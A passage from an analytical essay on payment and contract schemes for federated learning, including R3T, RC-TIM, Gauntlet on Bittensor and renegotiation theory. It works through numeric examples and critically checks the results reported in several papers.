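Effort costs the device δe²/2, where δ is the same for every device, so it does best by choosing effort e = θh(t)/δ. Here θh(t) works like the price per unit in the running example. The rate and the effort are both proportional to h, so the bonus is proportional to h². A device that joins in round 1 does about 1.8 times the work of an equally capable one that joins in round 10, and earns about 3.4 times the bonus.

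More capable devices get packages with more work, and they join in the same round as less capable devices or earlier. The server finds the joining rounds by searching through the combinations. With ten device types and 25 rounds, there are about 131 million combinations in which no type joins later than a less capable one.

R3T detects the critical period during training by tracking the size of the gradients, which reflects how much the data is still changing the model. The period continues as long as this size grows by at least 1% from one round to the next. But the server can measure the gradients only after devices have trained, and owners need to know the bonus before they agree. The server therefore has to estimate in advance how long the period will last.

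A bonus that falls over time gives owners no reason to delay. But some owners can't plug in their phones until later, so part of the bonus would reward others for happening to be able to plug in earlier.

#### The comparison with other payment schemes

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 25 rounds, the first ten of them critical, with 15 devices and a budget of 60 per round. When the server could not see the devices' types, R3T earned it up to 7.2% more than a contract that ignored time, and 23.1% more than a fixed price per unit of effort.

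The 7.2% gain depends on the assumption that early work is worth more to the server. The server's profit formula multiplies the value of the work by h(t), the same function that sets the bonus, so the 7.2% is an estimate of what a time-aware contract would gain if early work really were that much more valuable.

The second figure combines the effects of two differences, because R3T has both a menu and terms that change over time. A fairer test would have compared R3T with a price that could also change over time.

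Nguyen and colleagues don't describe their price of 2.4 as optimised. If devices have the same effort costs as under R3T, with δ = 1, each supplies 2.4 units and receives 5.76. A unit is worth at least 20 to the server, so without a budget the best price would be 10 or more. Paying ten devices at 2.4 per unit costs 57.6, almost the whole budget, so they may have chosen 2.4 because it was the most the server could afford. But paying 15 devices at that price would cost 86.4, which exceeds the budget.

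On these assumptions, the price should have outperformed R3T. Ten devices would earn the server at least 422 per round at a price of 2.4. In a separate test with ten devices and the same budget, R3T earned about 312 in the first round, when the bonus is highest. Either the simulated devices responded to the price in a way Nguyen and colleagues don't describe, or the comparison contains an error. Until it's clear which, the 23% is weak evidence for R3T.

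The paper also reports that R3T paid out about 96% less than the fixed price. That can't be right under a shared budget. R3T pays more than 1 to each of ten types, or more than 10 per round, so the fixed price would have had to pay out more than 250 per round. Perhaps the fixed price paid 96% more than R3T, which would fit within the budget.

#### Why the informed server earned less

With a budget of 60, a server given every device's type earned 375, while one given only the frequency of each type earned 312. With a budget of 30, the server given every device's type earned less than the other, 266 compared with 311.

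This could not happen if the informed server's contract were optimal, because the server could offer each device the package that device would have chosen from the other server's menu, and earn the same 311. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the informed server spends its limited budget on the most capable devices and can afford fewer of them. That may be what happened in the simulation, but then the contract was not the best one available.

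The salary is the likely cause. In this model, joining takes three units of a device's time for every unit of salary, so a higher salary leaves the device worse off as well as costing the server money. An informed server should therefore pay no salary. The derivation instead copies the usual last step of contract design, in which the server lowers pay until each device just breaks even, but in this model the server has to raise the salary to reach that point.

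The informed server pays every device a salary worth a quarter of its bonus, which wastes a fifth of the budget. The other server pays most types less salary, because it has to leave the more capable ones a surplus. That would explain why the informed server did worse when money was short.

#### The training experiment

Nguyen and colleagues also trained real models with ten simulated devices on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. R3T reached the target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with about 61 for conventional federated learning. Its final accuracy was up to 9% higher when the data was spread very unevenly across devices.

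In the experiment, devices were assumed to follow the contract, and those with the most varied data trained early. The results therefore support the idea that good data is worth having early, but they don't show whether a bonus would persuade owners to provide it. Running the same devices in a different order would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of better data.

R3T records its contracts and payments on a blockchain. On a test version of the Ethereum network, fees came to about 1.15 ether for ten devices over 81 rounds, or about 0.0014 ether per device per round. That would probably be more than a phone owner could earn from a round.

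### Contracts for asynchronous training

If the server trains *asynchronously*, without waiting for every device, a device can start from the current model whenever it arrives, and the server no longer needs a separate recruitment phase. But a slow device returns a *stale* update, based on a model that has since changed.

*Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory* describes a contract menu for this setting. At regular intervals, the server combines whichever updates are ready, and slower devices deliver theirs in a later round. A device's type is the quality of its data, which depends on how much data it has and how closely the mix matches that of the data as a whole. Each package sets a reward and an effort, defined as the number of training passes times the amount of data.

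The server pays only for updates that pass a screening step, which considers the device's type, the staleness of the update and how well the device has learned. The contract assumes that the chance of passing equals the device's type, θ, so a device with θ = 0.8 receives 80% of its package's reward on average, and one with θ = 0.4 receives 40%. Because a given effort uses the same energy on both, devices with better data gain more from a large package and choose one.

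Under this ranking, the devices with the best data tend to return the stalest updates. The contract assumes that all processors run at the same speed, so a device that takes on more work finishes later. The server's profit formula penalizes delay but leaves out the harm that a stale update does to the model. The packages also don't depend on when a device joins, so the contract deals with slow devices but not late arrivals.

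In simulations with handwritten digits, the scheme's accuracy was 3.12% higher than that of standard federated averaging and 5.84% higher than that of FedProx, a variant designed for devices that differ widely. The scheme also reached a given accuracy in less computing time. But it changed both the payments and how the server combines updates, so these results are weak evidence for the effect of the contract itself.

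A posted price would be easier to adapt. In the running example, if staleness cut the value of a unit from 12 to 8, the best price would fall from 6 to 4. The server could publish a price for each degree of staleness, and a device could join at any time without a new contract. But the device's owner would bear the risk of a slow connection and might want a higher price because of it.

### Training runs that pay in tokens

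Open training runs on blockchains already pay participants who come and go. *Covenant-72B* describes a run on the Bittensor network that trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, so the participants were very different from phone owners. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds.

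The system combined at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and the system accepted 16.9 of them. It rejected the rest because they failed its checks or scored too low. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

Low participation still caused a delay. Around the middle of the run, the operators held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps because they had too few participants to process the planned data on schedule. At 30 steps per round, that is 450 rounds, or nearly a week.

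The run used Gauntlet, a payment system that Lidin and colleagues had first used for a smaller model. After each round, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest participant's score from everyone's, squares the results, and pays tokens in proportion to the squares. If four participants score 0, 1, 2 and 3, they receive 0%, 7%, 29% and 64% of the tokens. The squaring is meant to make one strong entry earn more than several weak ones from the same owner.

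Gauntlet is in effect a reward pool, so it adjusts to arrivals without a forecast. The shares always add up to 100%. If half of 24 equal participants left, pay would double for those who stayed, which would attract replacements. By contrast, the server in the model of Wang and colleagues needs the arrival rate and the spread of costs before it can set its prices.

*Covenant-72B* partly credits the payment system for the quick replacement of participants who left. That is plausible, but the run did not compare this system with another way of paying, and the mid-run shortage shows that the adjustment was not always enough. The token's value can also change for reasons unrelated to training, so it is hard to tell what participants were responding to.

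Gauntlet puts newcomers at a disadvantage because part of each participant's score is a running average that starts at zero. A newcomer has to pass several evaluations before it earns its full share. The system also ignores updates that arrive outside a short window at the end of each round and cuts the running average by a quarter after each failed check, which favours participants who stay connected. The payment formula has no bonus for early rounds, so it pays too little at the start if critical learning periods matter in runs like this.

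An earlier competition on Bittensor was even harder on latecomers because the winner took the whole reward. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, this encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing them. IOTA's proportional pay lets a newcomer earn something without first beating the leader.

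## When devices leave or change, and terms are revised

A server that admits devices as they arrive will also lose some before they finish their work, as Google's system did. Luo and colleagues say that requiring every device to take part in every round is generally impractical, so a payment scheme needs a rule for devices that stop early.

### What a departure does to each scheme

A posted price needs no special rule for devices that leave early, because the payments stop when they leave. At 6 per unit, a low-cost device that quits after 3 of its 6 units receives 18, and neither side owes the other anything.

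A reward pool is shared among the devices that stay. For example, with a pool of 100 and a unit cost of 1, five devices supply 16 units each and receive 20 each. If one leaves before doing any work and the others carry on as planned, the remaining four receive 25 each, and the server still pays 100 but gets 64 units instead of 80. If the four learn of the departure in time to compete for the larger shares, they supply 75 units in total.

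Packages are harder to handle because each sets a single payment for the whole job. Paying in proportion to the work done would reward a device for stopping early. Suppose a low-cost device signs for 12 units for a total of 80 and stops after 6. The first 6 units cost it 18 and the last 6 would have cost 54, so with half the payment, 40, it keeps 22, compared with 8 for finishing the job. In effect, proportional pay turns the package into a posted price of 6.67 per unit. Both types would then sign for the larger package and stop early, the low-cost device at 6.67 units and the high-cost device at 3.33, and the server would earn 26.7 instead of 48.

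The server can pay up to 26 for the half-finished package without giving the device a reason to stop on purpose. At 26, the device covers its cost and makes a profit of 8, the same as it would by finishing. The right amount depends on what the package specifies. If it sets a processor speed, a device that leaves halfway through has used about half the energy, so half the pay is about right.

### Paying devices that may not finish

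Most tasks last many rounds, and the server has to decide when to pay. Let h be the chance that a device has to leave early, C its cost for the whole task, and C′ its cost up to the point where it leaves. If the server pays T at completion, pays S to a device that leaves, and keeps a deposit D from it, the participation constraint becomes

(1 − h)T + h(S − D) ≥ (1 − h)C + hC′

In this example, a high-cost device supplies 4 units in each of ten rounds, at a cost of 16 per round, and has a 10% chance of having to leave after the fifth round. Its expected cost is 152. The table shows the smallest total payment it would accept for ten rounds.

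| Terms | Device receives if it leaves | Payment needed for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after each round | 80 | 160 |
| Pay at completion, with 40 for early leavers | 40 | 164.4 |
| Pay at completion only | 0 | 168.9 |
| Pay at completion, with a deposit of 90 | −90 | 178.9 |

The server's expected bill is 152 under each set of terms, because what it recovers from devices that leave offsets the extra it pays those that stay. So if owners don't mind risk and the server knows how likely devices are to leave, stricter terms cost it nothing on average.

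Stricter terms discourage devices from leaving by choice. Under pay per round, a device whose cost rises above 16 after the fifth round will quit. If all the pay comes at completion, it will quit only if its cost rises above about 34 for each remaining round. Stricter terms also drive away unreliable devices. One with a 30% chance of having to leave would lose about 18 on average under pay at completion, so it wouldn't sign up. Losing such devices has a drawback as well as a benefit, since phones with poor connections may hold data that the others lack.

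Late payment also means the server could refuse to pay devices once it has their work. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* guards against this by having buyers lock their fees in an escrow account before each round. But if the round fails, the buyers get their money back and even contributors who did their part receive nothing. If one round in ten failed for reasons outside a device's control, the device would need about 11% more per successful round to break even.

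*BlockFLA* (2020), a blockchain design, requires participants to put down a deposit, which is returned when training ends. Participants who catch another sabotaging the model receive its deposit, but a participant who wrongly accuses another loses its own. Honest participants therefore have money tied up until training ends, and they may not be able to predict when that will be. Tian and colleagues instead charge their registration fee one round at a time, so a device that drops out risks at most one fee.

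*SettleFL* (2026), a system for settling rewards on a blockchain, is stricter about misconduct. The first dishonest act by anyone ends the training rounds, and the system then settles the dispute, imposes penalties and distributes the rewards. This makes cheating easier to analyse, but it also lets one participant end everyone else's contract early.

None of these rules would suit a phone whose owner merely unplugged it. A server could let such a device keep part of its pay, as long as finishing is worth at least as much to the device, and save the harsher penalties for cheating. It could also consider a device's record. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, combine rewards and penalties with reputations that change over time.

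### New terms at the halfway point

The server can offer a new contract to a device that can't keep to its current one, instead of penalising it. Tan, Tang and Yu (2025) propose a scheme called RC-TIM that does this, in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*. The server sorts devices into types by how much data they hold. Each contract in its menu sets a reward and an amount of effort, defined as the number of training passes multiplied by the amount of data. After some rounds, the server uses what it has observed to revise its estimate of each device's type, and offers new terms. A device that refuses them keeps its old contract.

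The revision follows Bayes' rule:

Pr(type | behaviour) = Pr(behaviour | type) × Pr(type) / Pr(behaviour)

For example, suppose a device is equally likely to be either of two types, and 80% of devices of the first type show a certain pattern of work, compared with 20% of the second. A device that shows this pattern has an 80% chance of being the first type.

In the experiments, 45 devices of 10 types trained image classifiers for 50 rounds. The server initially assumed that all types were equally common. At round 25 it could offer new terms if it had spent no more than half its budget and the model was still improving. The table compares the server's total payoff with its payoff under the same kind of contract without revision.

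| Images | Data across devices | Unrevised contract | RC-TIM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Even | 7,676 | 7,720 | 0.6% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Uneven | 7,020 | 7,337 | 4.5% |
| Characters (EMNIST) | Even | 7,716 | 7,920 | 2.6% |
| Characters (EMNIST) | Uneven | 5,866 | 5,929 | 1.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Even | 3,467 | 4,448 | 28.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Uneven | 3,870 | 4,318 | 11.6% |

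The paper's headline gains are larger but inconsistent, at up to 45.76% in the abstract and up to 32% in the introduction. Both figures appear to be averages over four rival schemes on the photographs alone, the first with uneven data and the second with even data. Three of the rivals are not menus: one rewards devices by estimated Shapley value, one selects participants, and one is an auction. None of the four is a Stackelberg scheme, so the experiments don't show how a revised menu compares with a price.

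Only the comparison with the unrevised contract isolates the effect of revision, and most of the gains in that comparison are small. Tan, Tang and Yu report no variation between runs, so a gain of 0.6% could easily be chance. The 28% gain is puzzlingly large. Both contracts should have been identical for the first 25 rounds, so the whole gain must come from the last 25. If the unrevised contract earned equal amounts in each half, revision must have raised the server's payoff in the second half by about 57%. Perhaps the first estimate of the types was badly wrong in that test, but Tan, Tang and Yu don't explain the gain.

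The scheme's stated purpose is to cope with devices that drop out or do only part of their work, but the description of the experimental set-up includes no device leaving. Each menu satisfies the incentive constraints on its own, but the theory does not cover how a device would choose its first package if it expected that choice to affect the second offer.

### The running example over two rounds

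Suppose the running example lasts two rounds, each device has the same cost in both, and the server can again verify the work. If the server offers the original menu in both rounds, it earns 48 + 48 = 96 per device.

After the first round, though, the server knows every device's type from the package it chose. High-cost devices are doing 4 units for 16, although 6 units would be efficient. The server kept that package small only to deter low-cost devices from taking it, which is no longer necessary. So it offers each high-cost device 36 for 6 units, and earns 36 from each instead of 32. It can't earn more from the low-cost devices, because they would refuse a pay cut and keep their old terms. The server earns 50 in the second round, and its total rises to 98.

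If devices had no right to keep the old terms, the server could also cut the low-cost device's pay from 80 to 72. It would then earn the full-information benchmark of 54 in the second round, for a total of 102.

Both figures depend on the low-cost devices not expecting the terms to change. A low-cost device that takes its own package keeps 8 in the first round and either 8 or nothing in the second, depending on whether it may refuse new terms. If it poses as a high-cost device by taking the smaller package, it also keeps 8 in the first round, and in the second it is paid 36 for work that costs it 18. It then keeps 26 in total, instead of 16 or 8.

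If every low-cost device does this and the server treats their choices as truthful, the server earns 32 and then 36. When devices may refuse new terms and more than one in fifteen low-cost devices poses this way, the server earns less by revising the terms than by repeating the menu.

The server could instead pay low-cost devices to be truthful. Each would have to make a profit of 26 over the two rounds, for example by receiving 98 for 12 units in the first round and 72 in the second.

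| What happens | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server repeats the menu | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| Server revises, devices may refuse, none foresees it | 48 | 50 | 98 |
| Server revises, devices may not refuse, none foresees it | 48 | 54 | 102 |
| Server revises, low-cost devices pose as high-cost | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| Server revises and pays low-cost devices to be truthful | 39 | 54 | 93 |

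Once devices expect the server to revise the terms, the most it can earn is 93, whether or not they may refuse the revision. If it offered every device the same package in the first round, it would learn nothing about them and earn 36 + 48 = 84. The server earns the most by promising never to use what it learns, as long as devices believe the promise.

### Why the promise is worth making

Economists worked this out in the 1980s for governments that regulate or buy from firms with hidden costs. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation Information in a continuing Relationship*, analyse a regulator that can commit to a policy for the whole relationship. If the firm's cost never changes, such a regulator does best by repeating the best one-period contract (noted in Laffont and Tirole, 1988), which is the policy behind the 96 in the example.

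Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, drop the assumption of commitment. They study a central planner who sets a factory's pay and revises it after seeing what the factory produces. The factory holds back output to avoid a more demanding scheme later. This is the *ratchet effect*, and the low-cost device that poses as a high-cost one does the same.

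Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) analyze an earlier version with two types and two periods. The efficient factory compares what it loses now by hiding its type with what it gains later. Depending on how the two compare, it always reveals its type, always hides it, or does each some of the time.

Their planner mostly pays a rate per unit with a fixed addition or deduction, and may raise the rate in the first period so that devices lose more by hiding their true costs. In the running example, a low-cost device that poses as a high-cost one does half the work it would like to. At a price of p, it loses p²/8 in profit, which is about 10 at a price of 9 and 18 at a price of 12.

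A posted price avoids the problem in the running example. The best price is 6 for either type, so a server that sticks to posted prices has no use for learning a device's type, and devices have no reason to hide it. But the server earns only 54 over two rounds, compared with 93 from a menu that devices expect it to revise. With other cost curves, the best price would differ between types, and some of the ratchet effect would return.

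The problem gets worse as the relationship gets longer if the server signs a new contract each round. Suppose four more rounds follow the first instead of one. A low-cost device could then gain 18 in each of them by posing as a high-cost one, so the server would have to pay it 152 for its first 12 units. Those units cost a high-cost device 144, so it could take the package once, keep 8 and leave. The server could keep high-cost devices away by making the package even larger, but the extra units would cost more than they are worth. Laffont and Tirole show that when costs vary continuously, a regulator that can't commit to future terms can't get all the firms in any range of costs to reveal their costs.

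#### Changes that both sides want

A written contract protects devices from a pay cut, but it doesn't stop changes that both sides want. For example, neither side has a reason to object when the server offers a high-cost device a larger package on acceptable terms. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, analyse such changes under the same rule as RC-TIM, in which the old contract stands if either side refuses. They point out that if the original contract can cover every eventuality, the chance to renegotiate can only hurt, because any helpful change could have been included from the start.

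*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) compares the two situations for a seller and a buyer with a private valuation. The parties sign either a series of short contracts, as in the case that seemed to earn 102, or a long one that they can't promise not to renegotiate, as in the case that seemed to earn 98.

A blockchain contract that fixes the menu for fifty rounds would stop the server from cutting pay, but the two sides could still agree to replace it with a second contract. According to Dewatripont and Maskin, the parties can benefit from making some choices impossible to observe. For federated learning, this suggests paying each device under a new anonymous identifier every round. The server would know how many devices took each package but not which ones, so it would have no basis for revising an individual device's terms. However, anonymity would also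 make it harder to blacklist devices that cheat.

Revision can benefit devices and raise the total gain. In the running example, devices keep 13 on average when the server pays them to be truthful, compared with 8 under the repeated menu, and the total gain rises from 104 to 106. *Commitment in Multiperiod Information Models* finds the same pattern when the buyer can commit to only one period at a time and the supplier must stay as long as the buyer treats it fairly. Compared with full commitment, total welfare is higher and the supplier is better off, but the buyer is worse off.

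In *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987), "fairly" means that later terms let the firm at least break even, given the costs it has revealed. The firm agrees not to quit as long as this holds. The paper gives an example in which both sides prefer this arrangement to having no commitment.

### When revision still pays

The argument against revising the terms depends on the assumptions that each device's cost is fixed, that the server's estimates were right and that the same devices come back. The case for revision is stronger if any of these is false.

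If costs change between rounds, a device's first choice is less useful for predicting its next one. Suppose each device draws a new cost at random in the second round. A low-cost device that signed for 12 units at 80 in both rounds has an even chance of becoming high-cost, and would then quit. Holding devices to their first packages would earn the server 48 in the first round and 32 in the second. Letting them choose again from the same menu would raise the second-round figure to 48.

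If the server and the devices could both commit, the server could earn even more by charging devices in the first round for the profit they expect in the second, before they know their costs. It would then earn 48 + 54 = 102, this time without relying on anyone failing to look ahead. But this works only if devices can't leave in the second round, which is the same difficulty as with entry fees at signing.

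A revision can also correct a mistake. In the earlier case of costs 1% above the estimates, raising both payments by 10% for the second round would bring the total to 59.2 instead of 32. Using individual choices gains far less in the running example. RC-TIM's assumption that all ten types are equally common is presumably a mistake of this kind, though usually a less harmful one.

The server can make such corrections without singling out devices, by estimating the costs and shares from the whole group's choices and offering everyone the same new menu. With thousands of devices, no single owner can noticeably change the estimate by choosing a different package, so owners have little reason to pose as another type. RC-TIM instead updates its belief about each device, which gives that device's owner the most to gain from misleading the server. The group method would be easier to manipulate with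 45 devices, or if owners coordinated.

Devices that soon leave for good have little reason to pose either. If a low-cost device has a 10% chance of returning for the second round, posing gains it 1.8 on average instead of 18, and a small bonus is enough to keep it truthful. Freixas and colleagues similarly find that when future rounds matter little enough, the best one-period scheme is still the best first offer. The server can use what it learns from departing devices to set better terms for new ones. That would suit a keyboard model trained on a few hundred of millions of phones at a time, since the same phone seldom returns.

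Sometimes neither side knows whether it will want to continue. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2015), in *Short-Term, Long-Term, and Continuing Contracts*, observe that the parties must then renegotiate a long contract if trading no longer benefits them, or replace a short one if it still does. Many parties use contracts that usually roll over. A server could likewise renew each device's choice of package every round unless the device changes it.

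### Choosing devices over many rounds

A server can also change which devices it hires instead of changing their terms. In *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the server holds an auction among smart vehicles in every round. It tracks how much data from each category, such as images of each digit, the model has trained on, and favours vehicles with data from underrepresented categories. Each time it hires a vehicle, it lowers that vehicle's score by 5% for later rounds so that vehicles with less data also get a turn.

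The server charges each winning vehicle a nonrefundable deposit before training and pays it a reward after it uploads its update. In each round, a vehicle's payoff is its reward minus its energy cost and the deposit. The server sets the deposit so that this payoff equals the amount the vehicle's presence adds to everyone's total gain. If the server raises the reward by 10, the deposit also rises by 10, so the payoff stays the same but the vehicle has 10 more to lose by quitting.

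The main tests simulated 100 vehicles, and the server hired 10 per round. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the model reached 50% accuracy in 26 rounds, compared with 41 when the server chose vehicles at random, and training used about 30% less energy. When the data was divided differently, training took 20 rounds instead of 49 and used 55% less energy. Without the 5% reduction, final accuracy in the first test fell from 56.7% to 51.1%, because vehicles with little data rarely took part.

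These results support considering earlier rounds when choosing devices. They don't test the payments, because the comparison schemes differ in how they choose vehicles and no simulated vehicle quits or lies.

The auction gives vehicles good reason to report their energy costs honestly within a round. It gives them less reason to report their data honestly, because a vehicle's payoff rises with the quality that the server calculates from its report. Tan, Liu and colleagues argue that vehicles can't exploit this because they don't know which categories the model lacks. Not knowing makes lying harder to plan, but a vehicle might still profit from claiming a wider variety of data than it has.

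Planning ahead is a problem here too. Winning a round lowers a vehicle's score in later rounds, so a vehicle that expects a more profitable round soon could overstate its cost now to avoid being hired. The reduction is only 5%, so the incentive to do this is probably small.
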